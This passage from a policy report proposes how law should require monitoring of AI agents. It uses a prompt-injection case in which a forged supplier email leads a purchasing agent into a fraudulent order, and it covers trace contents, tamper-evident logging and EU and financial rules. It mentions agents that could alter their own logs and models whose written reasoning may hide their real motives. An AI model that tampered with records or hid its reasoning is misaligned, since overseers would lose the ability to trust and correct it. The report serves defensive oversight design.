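A monitoring rule for AI agents could also face FERC's difficulty with low-impact systems. An organization cannot monitor agents it does not know about, and an employee can start one without telling the IT department. The rule would therefore have to require organizations to list their agents before they start monitoring them, or at the same time.

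The 2026 audits exposed a related problem with exempting small operators. Ampyx Cyber reports that several companies had each rated their power generation as low impact, although affiliates or outside firms controlled it from a single point. The combined generation met the criteria for medium impact. Similarly, a software firm might run purchasing agents for 500 manufacturers, each too small for the law to cover.

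#### Why watching traffic is not enough

The grid's monitoring methods transfer less well to AI agents. Monitoring may detect an intruder when he connects to machines he has no reason to use, but an agent uses valid credentials. A purchasing agent misled by a forged quote connects to the same mail server, database and supplier websites as usual. Human insiders pose some of the same difficulty. An employee who copies files to an unfamiliar machine produces unusual traffic, but one who misuses a system he operates every day may not.

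Normal traffic is also hard to define for an agent. Control systems can be quite repetitive, and ITC described its own traffic as "fixed" and "small-scale". Even so, the trade associations told FERC that establishing a baseline is challenging, and that "baseline" could mean anything from separating real alarms from false ones to mapping every packet between every device. An agent's work varies much more. The purchasing agent may reorder filters on Monday and compare 30 new suppliers on Tuesday, and a model update may change how it does both. A baseline strict enough to catch the fraud would probably flag many harmless runs.

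A simpler baseline could still work for an agent with a narrow job. The purchasing agent never needs the payroll server, so even one connection to that server should raise an alarm. Such a baseline is less useful for an agent that writes software for the whole company, since few systems are clearly off limits to it.

Network traffic also shows that a connection was made, but not why. Storing the full contents of the traffic, which FERC mentions as an option, could reveal the change to the supplier table if the traffic was not encrypted. Some harmful actions, such as deleting files on the agent's own machine, produce no network traffic. The main record of an agent's work therefore has to be its trace.

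Traffic data is still a useful check on the trace. The program that runs the agent writes the trace, which could be incomplete because of a fault or because the agent has altered it. A network sensor can be a separate device that the agent cannot access. If the sensor records a connection that is missing from the trace, someone should find out why. Sensors may also reveal unregistered agents.

#### Wording and timing

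R3 needs little change to apply to agents, since traces also need protection from deletion and alteration, but R1 and R2 would need much more change. Suppose a law copied them and replaced "network activity" with "agent activity". The manufacturer could comply by recording its agent's orders, flagging any above £3,000 and having someone look at the flagged ones every Friday. The forged order is below £3,000, so it would not be flagged. R2 would not require the manufacturer to keep any record of it, because nobody had judged it anomalous.

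A drafter would also have to decide how much expertise to assume organizations have. Microsoft asked FERC to require that operators have the staff and procedures to use monitoring. FERC thought a separate requirement unnecessary because operators could not meet the other objectives without adequate staff. That assumption may be reasonable for a company that runs part of the power grid, but a parts manufacturer may have no security staff at all.

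The grid's timetable would be far too slow for agents, given how quickly models outgrew AISI's cyber ranges in 2026. The grid's main reasons for delay, such as buying sensors and scheduling outages, also apply much less to agents, because the program that runs an agent can often record a trace after a change in settings. Starting with the most critical sites, as the grid does, would still make sense. A law could begin with agents that can spend money or change live systems, and give operators months instead of years to comply.

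## Who should have to monitor, and what present law already asks

The grid rule applies to companies that run the networks they must monitor. With AI agents, the evidence and controls are often spread across several companies. For the purchasing agent, those companies could be the developer that trained the model, the cloud company whose computers run the agent, the manufacturer that operates it and the supplier whose website takes the order.

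### What each party can see and stop

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | What it cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, if the model runs on its servers | Text going into and out of the model, for all customers | A customer's access, or the model itself | Whether the manufacturer wanted the order |
| Cloud or platform host | Machines, logins and connections, plus the trace if it also runs the agent software | A machine or an account | What the agent was supposed to do |
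| Operator | Instructions, mail, database changes and orders | A run, a login or an order | Whether other operators have the same problem |
| Owner of the system the agent acts on | Requests that reach its own system | A request or an account | Why the request came and, sometimes, whether an agent sent it |

The operator, in this case the manufacturer, should have the main duty to monitor. Only it can readily connect the forged quote, the change to its supplier table and the order, and then ask the purchasing officer whether she wanted a new supplier. It also sets the agent's permissions, so it can narrow them after a near miss.

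But a law that bound only operators could leave them to manage risks they have little practical control over. Gardhouse and colleagues cite US experience suggesting that software providers have sometimes passed risk management on to users in this way, which works badly when users have little control. The manufacturer cannot repair the model and may not know that a new version has replaced the one it tried out. Developers should therefore have to announce such changes and describe known failures. They should also have to either give operators the chain of thought or monitor it themselves and share any alarms.

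Developers can also notice attacks that no single operator would recognize. If 50 manufacturers receive the same forged quote in one morning, each sees one odd email, but the developer could see that the emails belong to one campaign. It makes sense to require developers to look for such patterns and warn their customers. Requiring them to judge individual orders makes less sense, because a developer can rarely tell a fraudulent purchase from an unusual one.

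A cloud company that only rents out computers knows even less about the purchase. It could keep records of logins and connections, and shut down a machine when the operator asks. If it also had to read customers' traces, more people would see private mail, and detection would probably improve little.

The owner of the system at the other end may not know that it is dealing with an agent. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) explains to public services and businesses that some agents sign their traffic, but others work through a customer's own browser and can look exactly like the customer. It suggests checking an agent's signature and permissions when it has them, and limiting important actions in every case. The limits include spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the action. A supplier could phone the manufacturer before accepting a large order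 for a new delivery address. These guardrails and approvals are not monitoring, but they protect people even when the operator is careless or is the attacker.

### Downloaded models on private servers

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download and run the model. The best of these models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a monitoring law has to cover them.

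If a hospital runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the developer cannot see what the model does or withdraw it. There may be no cloud host either. One advantage for the hospital is that the model's full output, including any chain of thought, stays on its own machines.

An operator's duty should therefore be the same whichever model it uses. This is technically feasible because an operator can monitor from the program around the model. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a design in which the model can only propose actions. A gateway allows or refuses each action, and a separate component, the only one with the logins needed to make changes, carries out those allowed. The design does not prevent prompt injection, but it limits what a misled agent can do. In a prototype on one machine, the checks added 4.4% to the processing load when many tasks ran at once. Rhodes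 and Kang work for a company, AlphaBitCore, and a real hospital's systems would be messier, but the result suggests that the extra processing need not be an obstacle.

Requiring operators to monitor their agents will not restrain a criminal, and if he uses a downloaded model, the developer cannot cut him off either. A cloud host might notice attacks leaving its network, but if the criminal uses his own machines, his targets have to defend themselves.

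### Agents hired from a vendor

The manufacturer might instead rent a finished purchasing agent from a software firm that runs it and keeps the trace. The manufacturer would then bear the losses but might see only the orders and emails.

Splitting the duty makes sense here. The vendor should run the monitor and give each customer access to its own traces, since it can build both once for all its customers. The manufacturer should be responsible for the permissions it grants and name someone to respond to alarms. A large hospital group could perhaps negotiate this in a contract, but a ten-person firm usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms, so the law should set the minimum.

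### Agents that staff never registered

An employee can install an agent on her work laptop and let it use her logins. The agent's activity on the mail server and the database then looks like hers, and the employer receives no trace.

Even heavily regulated businesses struggle to keep up with their staff's use of AI. In *AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026), a discussion between lawyers and a specialist from the records company Smarsh, one lawyer says that financial firms often work out what to record only after staff have started using a tool. Their legal teams do not want to obstruct AI and find it hard to refuse without firm guidance. A parts manufacturer with no compliance department will probably know even less about what AI its staff are running.

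A good rule would require employers to search regularly for agents, and would treat any agent that a reasonable search would have found as one the employer knew about. Limiting the duty to agents the employer knew about would give employers a reason not to look, while extending it to every agent could make an employer liable for one that an employee had deliberately hidden. Employers could also make approved agents easy to obtain. Banning agents would probably push some staff to use them on personal devices, where the employer can see even less.

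### What binds now and what is advice

Most existing rules and guidance on monitoring agents come from the EU AI Act and financial regulators. In the US, FINRA, an industry body that oversees brokerage firms, discussed agents in its 2026 oversight report. In the UK, the most direct guidance is *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers. Singapore has a framework for agents in any industry.

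| Source of the duty | What it says about monitoring | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Operators monitor high-risk systems | Binding law, postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers collect and analyse data on high-risk systems after sale | Binding law, with no practical effect until the same dates |
| FINRA's 2026 oversight report | Brokerage firms consider how to track and restrict agents | Advice, but existing rules on supervision and records bind now |
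| FCA guidance on agents | Financial firms understand their agents and control them in real time | Guidance, but existing duties to customers bind now |
| UK regulators' "effective practices" on AI and cyber risk | Financial firms continuously monitor their own weaknesses | Advice |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Organizations test, limit and monitor agents | Voluntary |

#### The EU AI Act

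Article 26 is the nearest thing in the Act to a general duty on operators to monitor AI. An operator of a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it, and must monitor it "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the operator has reason to think following the instructions could create a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. Article 12 requires the system to generate logs. The operator must keep the logs it controls, and Article 19 requires the same of the provider.

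The phrase about instructions gives the provider a lot of influence over how closely its customers monitor their agents. If the instructions for a high-risk agent call for checking a sample of decisions each month, an operator that does so has a good argument that it has complied, even if its agent can do serious damage in an afternoon. A drafter who wants faster monitoring should set a minimum in the law and let providers add to it. Under the Act, banks and other financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of EU financial law, so the duty's effect on them depends heavily on how well those rules deal with agents.

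Article 72 binds the provider, which for the purchasing agent would be the software firm that sells it. The provider must collect and analyse data on how its high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime, including, where relevant, how they interact with other AI systems. This could reveal problems between a purchasing agent and a sales agent that testing each one separately had missed. But the data is meant to show whether the product still complies with the Act, and a provider could probably establish that from performance figures and customer complaints, without watching individual runs. Article 73 also requires the provider to report serious incidents.

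Both articles apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, such as a part of a lift, or if its provider intends it for certain uses in one of eight listed areas, including education, employment and justice. The purchasing agent is neither. A hospital's emergency triage system is on the list, but an agent that reschedules operations probably is not, even though a mistake by either could hurt a patient.

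General-purpose agents are harder to classify because they have no single intended use. Under the European Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer in the terms is not enough if the other documents show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. If the final guidelines keep this approach, many more agents could fall under Articles 26 and 72, but providers could still avoid those articles by drafting their documents carefully.

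Suppose a vendor does this and a hospital then adapts the agent for triage anyway. Under Article 25(2), as amended in 2026, the hospital becomes the provider, with the provider's duties. The vendor would normally have to help by supplying technical documents, describing known failures and giving access for testing. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the vendor is excused from helping if it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. The hospital, which knows least about the model, could end up with the heaviest duties and no right to the vendor's help. That may be fair if the hospital ignored a clear warning, but it does not protect the patients. A monitoring law should require vendors to hand over traces and disclose known failures, regardless of the intended use stated in their terms.

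The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that changed Article 25(2), also postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the eight listed areas, and on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, for regulated products. The Act's monitoring duties for high-risk systems, including agents, therefore do not yet apply. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, which already apply.

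#### Financial regulators

Financial rules usually depend on what a firm does, not on the software it uses. A brokerage firm has to supervise its business and keep records whether a person, a spreadsheet or an AI agent does the work.

FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, track its actions and restrict what it does, and when to involve a person. These suggestions aren't binding, but Rhodes and Kang link them to rules that are, including FINRA's Rule 3110 on supervision and the US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 on records. A firm that let an agent trade unsupervised could violate Rule 3110 even if it broke no rule about AI.

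Relying on existing rules saves regulators from having to define an agent, but it leaves firms unsure how the rules apply in some cases. It is fairly clear that a brokerage firm must keep records of what its chatbot tells customers, according to Diana and colleagues. It is much less clear whether the firm must keep the output of agents that work only inside it, and practice varies. Some firms keep the output of Microsoft's Copilot for longer in case regulators ask for it.

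The FCA has taken a similar approach in Britain, where it relies on existing frameworks and does not plan extra regulations for AI. Under its guidance on agents from 24 November 2026, a financial firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance even if a third party supplied the AI, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026). The firm should be able to show how much autonomy its systems have, what risks they create and how it controls those risks in real time. The guidance gives the firm a strong reason to demand traces from its vendor, but no legal right to them.

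The FCA also addresses firms whose customers use agents, which few regulators have done. A bank should work out how to tell when it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has allowed the agent to do, and whether to accept payment instructions from it. The FCA therefore treats the bank as the owner of a system that someone else's agent acts on.

On 19 November, five days before the guidance on agents, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the financial soundness of banks and insurers, published "effective practices" on AI and cyber risk. These call for firms to continuously monitor their own weaknesses, such as wrongly configured systems, starting with those that face the outside world. They do not call for monitoring agents. The practices are neither binding nor part of the regulators' formal expectations, according to Financial News' *UK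 regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026). They do contain a useful test for human oversight, which should be "capable of changing outcomes". A reviewer who reads the purchasing agent's traces a week after the filters arrive would not meet this test.

Shepherd (2026) reports in *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* that the regulators' draft guidance on cyber resilience, published the same day, explains how existing rules apply and adds no new ones.

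#### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, applies to agents in every industry, so it would cover the purchasing agent. The framework advises organizations to limit an agent's tools and data before they use it, to decide which actions need human approval, and to test the agent and keep monitoring it afterwards. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to a person or department responsible for it. That would help an investigator distinguish the agent's actions from those of the purchasing officer whose mailbox it uses.

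The framework is voluntary, so it can describe good practice without specifying who pays for it or what happens to an organization that ignores it. Someone drafting a monitoring requirement could borrow much of its content but would have to add a threshold for when the requirement applies.

### Choosing a threshold

A law could require monitoring based on an organization's size, the capability of the models it uses, the permissions its agents hold, or its sector. The choice makes a large difference to organizations as varied as a hospital, a ten-person accountancy firm that pays its clients' bills, and a frontier laboratory (a company that develops the most capable models).

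| Threshold | Hospital | Ten-person accountancy firm | Frontier laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Covered, including an agent that only drafts the canteen menu | Exempt, even if its agent can empty a client's account | Usually covered, but a revenue test could miss a new laboratory with few sales |
| Model ability | Covered only if it uses a leading model, though a weaker one could also alter prescriptions | Covered if it uses a leading model, even just to draft newsletters | Covered |
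| Permissions | Covered for agents that can change prescriptions, but not for one that searches public guidelines | Covered if an agent can pay bills | Covered for agents that can change its code or start training runs |
| Sector | Covered if the law lists healthcare | Covered if the law lists accountancy | Missed unless the law lists AI development |

Permissions are the best main threshold, because they determine most directly what an agent can damage. A reasonable starting point would be to cover any agent that can do at least one of the following:

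- spend money or commit the organization to a contract
- change or delete data or software in live use
- send confidential information outside the organization
- grant permissions or start other agents

The third item matters because read-only access can sound safer than it is. An agent that can read patients' records and open web pages may be able to leak the records, even if it cannot change them.

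Operators could try to avoid the threshold by dividing work among agents. One agent might read the mail and pass a recommendation to another that pays suppliers. To prevent this, the law should count the combined permissions of agents that pass work to each other. The threshold would also cover some agents that are harmless in practice, because they inherit all of an employee's permissions but use only a few. Their operators could avoid the duty to monitor by removing the permissions the agents don't need, which would also make the agents safer.

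Size is better used to decide how much an organization has to do. The accountancy firm could comply by choosing an agent whose vendor runs the monitor and naming one person to take the vendor's calls. A hospital should have someone available around the clock if its agents can change prescriptions at any hour. The vendor should not face lighter duties because its customers are small, so the law should count all the agents it runs for them together.

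Model ability is a useful extra threshold for developers but a poor one for ordinary operators. A frontier laboratory's agents may be working on the next model, and a failure could affect everyone who later uses that model, so stricter duties make sense there, such as outside checks of the monitoring. An ordinary operator like the accountancy firm cannot measure model ability, and a threshold based on today's leading models could be out of date within months.

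Sector rules can build on regulators that already know the industry, as in finance. A hospital inspector would understand why an agent should never change a dose without a pharmacist's approval better than a general AI regulator would. But a law limited to a few sectors would miss agents that do much the same work elsewhere. For example, a purchasing agent can lose as much money for a parts manufacturer as for a bank.

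### Why an inventory has to come first

An organization cannot apply a threshold based on permissions, or judge its own monitoring, until it knows which agents it has and what they can do. A hospital might report that it reviews every trace it receives, but if half its agents send no traces, those agents go unmonitored.

The list can be short. For each agent, it should give:

- what the agent is for, and who answers for it
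- the model and version, and who hosts them
- the tools and permissions the agent has, including any it inherits from an employee
- where its traces are, and who can read them
- who can stop it, and how

When the manufacturer fills in the last two lines, it might find that the vendor keeps the traces and that the only person who can suspend the agent's login works office hours. It could fix both problems before buying any monitoring software.

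An employer can sensibly start by asking staff, but also needs evidence that does not depend on their memory or honesty. Expense claims may show subscriptions to AI services. Network records may show regular connections to a developer's servers, and login records may show accounts in use through the night. A downloaded model is harder to find because it may need no subscription or outside connection. Software scans and checks for unusually heavy use of graphics chips can help, but neither will find a model on an employee's own computer.

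Some agents exist for only a few minutes because another agent starts them for one task and then shuts them down. Listing each one would be pointless, so the operator could instead register the agent that starts them and the most powerful permissions it can pass on. The traces would record the individual runs.

The list will go out of date whenever someone adds a tool or changes a model, so the law should require an update after each such change instead of relying on an annual review. An organization can enforce this most simply by refusing a login to any agent that is not on the list. An employee could still lend an agent her own login, so the employer also has to search for unlisted agents.

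A law could require the inventory within about three months and monitoring, which is more expensive, some months later. Regulators could use the first inventories to check the threshold before the monitoring requirement takes effect. If almost every agent in a hospital turned out to be covered, regulators would have time to find out whether the threshold was too broad or the hospital had given its agents too much access.

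## What the records must contain and how they are kept trustworthy

An inventory shows which agents an organization has, but an investigator needs an agent's trace to find out what it did at a particular time. The trace's usefulness depends on the fields it contains, and a law that requires only "logs" would let whoever built the agent choose those fields.

### A record for the purchasing agent

Suppose the purchasing agent starts a second agent (a "sub-agent") only to compare the quotes. The sub-agent reads the forged quote and recommends the new supplier. The purchasing agent registers the supplier and, with the purchasing officer's approval, orders from it. The table shows a record of the order, with invented details.

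| Field | Record of the forged order | Question an investigator could not answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Purchasing agent 02, Leeds | Which of the company's agents placed the order? |
| Version | Model release of 3 November, instructions version 14, tool list version 6 | Was this the version the company had tested? |
| Who delegated the task | Purchasing officer, user 417 | Who can say whether the company wanted a new supplier? |
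| Authority granted | Search mail, edit the supplier table, order up to £3,000, until 18:00 | Did the agent exceed its authority, or had someone given it too much? |
| Place in the run | Run 8841, step 9, after the agent added supplier 78 in step 7 | What led up to the order? |
| Links to sub-agents | Started run 8842 to compare quotes | Which agent read the forged quote? |
| Tool call and arguments | Place order: supplier 78, 60 filters at £38, deliver to Leeds | What did the agent order, and from whom? |
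| Result | Accepted, confirmation number 55102 | Did the order go through? |
| Automatic checks | Allowed: supplier on the approved list, total under £3,000 | Did the guardrail break down, or was its condition too weak? |
| Approval | User 417 at 14:31:50, who saw "60 filters, £2,280" | Did a person approve the order, and what did she know? |
| Time | 14:32:08, by the recorder's clock | Could anyone have stopped the order? |

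The results of tool calls are as important as the calls. The sub-agent's trace might show that it opened email 512, but only the text of the email reveals the planted instruction. If someone later deletes the email, the trace may hold the only copy.

A record can have many fields and still lack this text. In Rhodes and Kang's design, each event has 18 fields, including who requested the action, whether the gateway allowed it and which event came before. Several of these fields are hashes, short codes calculated from data stored elsewhere. A hash can show that a saved copy of the email is genuine, but nobody can reconstruct the email from it. Rhodes and Kang therefore also store the tools' responses, so a reviewer can replay a run with its original inputs even if the supplier has since changed its prices. A law should require the contents themselves and treat hashes as an addition.

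Tuan and Sanyal offer a format for recording the authority granted to an agent. It covers the agent's permitted actions, its subject area, conditions that must always hold, the regulations that apply and one of four levels of autonomy. At the first level, the agent only makes suggestions. At the second, a person approves its plan. At the third, it acts within set limits and refers uncertain cases to a person. At the fourth, it acts freely within its limits and reports afterwards. If the record omits the level, an investigator who finds no approval cannot tell whether one was required.

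The record of an approval should come from the system in which the person gave it, because a model may write "the plant manager has approved this" after reading it in a forged email. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) applies this principle to consent under EU data protection law. The monitor it describes accepts consent only from the application's consent system. If a customer types that she agreed to marketing yesterday, the monitor treats this as ordinary text and blocks the marketing email.

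Kahani and colleagues also keep two traces of each run. One contains only the actions that the monitor let through, and the other contains every attempted action and the monitor's verdict on it. The law should require the second kind. An agent that tries to open the payroll database 12 times and fails each time has done no damage, but the operator should know about the attempts.

The timestamps should come from a clock the agent does not control, and the operator should synchronize that clock with those of its other systems. If the mail server's clock runs two minutes fast, the forged quote can appear to have arrived after the order it caused.

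### What the standards settle

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs that help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and that help both the provider and the operator monitor it. The Act names specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for agents, although the biometric list shows that a legislature can write one.

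The minimum period for keeping these logs is six months, under Article 19 for providers and Article 26 for operators.

The European standards body CEN is working out what Article 12 means in practice. Its May 2026 draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines traceability as being able to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". An account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The purchasing agent would pass because it was the right version and was buying filters, as intended, so a log could satisfy this definition without containing the forged email.

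CEN also defines harm as injury to health or interference with fundamental rights, and counts damage to property only when it can lead to one of these. That follows the AI Act's aims, but a general monitoring law that used the same definition would leave out most fraud.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 24970, covers logging by AI systems of every kind. A log entry can include a time, source, event type, data and severity level. Providers choose which events to log according to risk, and must explain their criteria in the system's technical documentation. This flexibility is understandable in a standard that has to suit both chatbots and medical scanners. The draft's introduction also acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. But the flexibility means that two firms selling similar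 purchasing agents could assess the risks differently and keep very different records.

Neither standard was ready for companies to rely on in 2026. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that CEN's standard was out for consultation. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed both as under development. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, gives ISO/IEC 24970 a 2026 number but still classes it as a project and offers only the 2025 draft. CEN plans to publish its standard at the end of May 2027, about six months before the first high-risk duties begin. Even after publication, companies that follow CEN's standard will be legally presumed to comply only once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal.

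OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, is closer to what engineers use every day. Its conventions for generative AI give standard names to details such as the agent, the model and the tool. Each step has an identifier and can include the identifier of the step that started it, so a reader can follow work from the purchasing agent to its sub-agent. These conventions would make it easier for an operator to combine traces from different vendors. But in 2025 the project still classed them as under development, and recording the text of messages and tool calls was optional.

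Rhodes and Kang point out that engineers built such tools to find faults, not to establish who authorized an action. Engineers also often keep only a sample of traces to save money. That is reasonable for diagnosing a slow website but not for recording payments, because a 5% sample would miss a single fraudulent order 19 times out of 20. A law should prohibit sampling for any agent above the permissions threshold.

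Work on agent identifiers addresses a different gap, which arises when an agent shares an employee's login. An existing internet standard, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, lets the agent present a token, or digital pass, that names both the employee and the software acting for her. If the agent starts a sub-agent, the token can list the whole chain. According to Tuan and Sanyal, NIST began an initiative in February 2026 on agents' identity, security and ability to work together.

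A model's name is too broad to identify an agent, because thousands of organizations may use the same model. The operator should give each deployed agent a permanent identifier and each run its own number, and record the version separately because it changes. A supplier receiving the order would also need a way to check the identifier, but there is no general register of agents to consult.

| Source | What it settles | What it leaves open | Must the operator keep the chain of thought? |
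|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Automatic logs for high-risk systems, kept for at least six months | The fields in an agent's log | Not mentioned |
| CEN's draft | What the logs must allow an authority or provider to verify | Losses that harm neither health nor fundamental rights | Not if the other records are enough to verify the version and purpose |
| ISO/IEC 24970 draft | The usual parts of a log entry, and a duty to justify what is logged | How much detail a given agent needs | Depends largely on the provider's assessment of risk |
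| OpenTelemetry's conventions | Common field names and links between steps | Who authorized the action, and how long to keep the record | No, recording message text is optional |
| Delegation tokens | Who is acting for whom | What the agent did | No |

### Whether to keep the chain of thought

The other records show what the model chose, but the chain of thought can also show why. After the forged order, the sentence "the email says to register this supplier first" in the chain of thought would point to prompt injection. A comparison of prices might instead suggest that the model had simply preferred a cheap offer, which would need a different fix.

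The model's written reasoning is weaker evidence than a tool call, though. A model can omit a reason that influenced it or give one that didn't, so an investigator should treat the text as a lead to check against the agent's recorded actions. Some developers give customers only a summary of the reasoning, or nothing. If the law required every operator to hold the full text, a manufacturer could not legally use those developers' models, however good its other records were.

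A workable rule would require whoever receives the chain of thought to keep it for as long as the rest of the trace. The operator would keep the text it receives and note whether it is the full text or a summary. The developer would keep any text it withholds and provide it during investigations of serious incidents. This would preserve the evidence without requiring developers to give their models' full reasoning to every customer.

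### Recording outside the agent's reach

An agent that can only search mail and place orders cannot edit its own log, but an agent that writes software may run commands on the same machine as the logging program. It could delete the log deliberately or while freeing disk space. The logging program should therefore run on a separate machine, under a login the agent cannot use. ISO/IEC allows the logging component to be inside or outside the AI system, so a law would have to specify that it be separate.

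In Rhodes and Kang's design, the component that carries out an action must first send the details to the recorder and receive a signed acknowledgement. If only that component holds the logins needed to make changes, every change leaves an entry. But if the agent can read a file containing an old database password, it can make changes without going through that component or the recorder. An auditor should check who holds the logins before relying on such a record.

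If an agent must record each action before taking it, it has to stop whenever the recorder fails. In normal use the delay is slight, about 2.7 milliseconds per run in one prototype. Stopping is the right default for a purchasing agent, since the officer can phone the supplier instead. A hospital might want an agent that pages doctors to keep working and store its entries temporarily until the recorder is back. ISO/IEC's draft requires providers to document how the system handles failures such as a full log, but lets them choose how to handle them. A law could require agents that spend money or change live systems to stop, with exceptions where stopping would be more dangerous than continuing.

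### Append-only storage and hash chains

Append-only storage accepts new entries but prevents anyone from changing or deleting old ones until a set date. Cloud companies sell it as a standard option. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already lets brokerage firms choose between this kind of storage and a system that keeps a full history of changes.

Hash chaining makes tampering visible. The recorder calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry changes every hash that follows.

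A toy hash chain reduces each entry to one number, adds the previous hash, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits as the new hash. The first entry has no predecessor, so its previous hash is 0.

| Entry | Calculation | Hash | Hash after someone changes supplier 78 to 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent opens email 512 | (0 + 512) × 37 = 18,944 | 944 | 944 |
| Agent adds supplier 78 | (944 + 78) × 37 = 37,814 | 814 | 445 |
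| Agent places order for £2,280 | (814 + 2,280) × 37 = 114,478 | 478 | 825 |

Suppose an employee who helped the fraudster wants the record to show that the agent added supplier 41, a firm the company has used for years. If he changes only the supplier number, the second entry no longer matches its hash of 814. He can recalculate that hash as 445, but then the third hash has to become 825. An auditor who kept a copy of the original final hash, 478, will easily see that the record was changed.

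Anyone could find a false entry that gives the right result under the toy rule. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose results are about 77 digits long. Nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same SHA-256 result.

Rhodes and Kang tested their own version by altering, reordering and deleting events and, in separate trials, by making changes without going through the gateway. They ran 10,000 trials of each type of attack. Their checking program rejected every corrupted trace and accepted every untouched one. They acknowledge that this result follows from how the system is built. The tests show that the mechanism works, but someone who stole the recorder's signing key could still produce a false record that passes.

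A hash chain also cannot reveal an entry that the recorder never wrote, or show that an entry was true. If the agent reports its own actions to the recorder, it can report false ones, and the chain will preserve them unchanged. The details should therefore come from the gateway or the tool, and an auditor should compare some of them with outside evidence, such as the supplier's invoice.

### Who holds the records

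A hash chain doesn't protect a log if one administrator can rewrite both the log and its hashes. The people who run the agent should not be able to delete its records. In a hospital, the security team could hold them. A ten-person firm has no separate team, so it could use a storage service whose locks even the firm's administrator cannot remove.

Records are hardest to trust when a vendor runs the agent, because the vendor holds the evidence of its own mistakes. The vendor could send each customer the latest hash every hour. Hashes are small and don't disclose anyone's mail, so the vendor has little reason to object. In a dispute, the customer could check the traces against the hashes it received. The vendor would have at most an hour to alter an entry without causing a mismatch, and it could send hashes more often for agents that handle large payments.

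### How long to keep records

| Rule | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Grid standard CIP-015-1 | Until the operator has dealt with the anomaly, with no minimum for other traffic |
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Six months |
| Payment-card industry's security standard, PCI DSS | Twelve months, with the latest three available for immediate analysis |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 for US brokerage firms | Three or six years for most records |

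If the forged order is placed in June and the auditor finds it nine months later, in March, a manufacturer that kept traces only for the AI Act's six-month minimum would have deleted the evidence in December. A manufacturer that followed the longer payment-card period would still have it.

CEN's draft has a better principle for serious cases. If a system could cause irreversible harm, its logs must last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For an agent that changes prescriptions, this could mean years, because some injuries appear slowly. The principle is hard to apply without a number, because the provider has to estimate how long it will take to discover the harm.

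Twelve months is a sensible minimum for keeping records of agents above the permissions threshold, with the latest three months ready to search. Regulators could set longer periods for sectors where harm takes longer to emerge. As soon as the operator suspects a problem with a run, it should also have to stop deleting records of that run and related ones. After the forged order, the related runs would include every run in which any agent dealt with supplier 78.

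Privacy law favours shorter retention periods, but different parts of a trace can be kept for different lengths of time. The operator could delete the text of emails after a year and keep an index of agents, tools, times and approvals for longer. In Rhodes and Kang's prototype, the compressed index used about 0.05 kilobytes per run. At that rate, an operator with 100,000 runs a day would add less than 2 gigabytes to the index each year.

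### What storage costs

If an organization's agents make 100,000 runs a day and each trace takes up 1 megabyte (about a million characters of plain text), the traces need 100 gigabytes of storage a day, or about 18 terabytes over six months.

Storing 18 terabytes costs about $420 a month, assuming a price of $0.023 per gigabyte per month, which is typical of what large cloud companies have charged for standard storage. Keeping a full year of traces doubles this to about $840, and keeping a second copy in separate custody doubles it again. A small firm with 100 runs a day would pay less than a dollar a month to store a year of traces.

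One megabyte is a generous allowance for ordinary office tasks. Rhodes and Kang measured about 3.2 kilobytes, after compression, for a run with 25 events. This excludes emails, web pages and other material that the agent read, which they estimate could add 10 to 100 times as much, or up to about a third of a megabyte.

Careless recording can make traces much larger, because the model typically receives the whole history of the run again at every step. If a run has 200 steps and each adds 5 kilobytes, the new material comes to 1 megabyte. A recorder that saves everything the model receives at each step would store about 100 megabytes, and the monthly bill for keeping six months of records would rise from $420 to about $42,000. The recorder should save each item once and refer back to it. It also has to note when the program drops or summarizes earlier text, so that an investigator can work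 out what the model received at each step.

Making traces searchable costs more than storing them. If a log service charged $0.50 per gigabyte to take in and index data, 100 gigabytes a day would cost about $1,500 a month. Having people or models read the traces can cost far more. It would still be a mistake to save money by recording less, because an operator that later decides to read more cannot recover an email it never recorded.

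## Finding misbehaviour in the records

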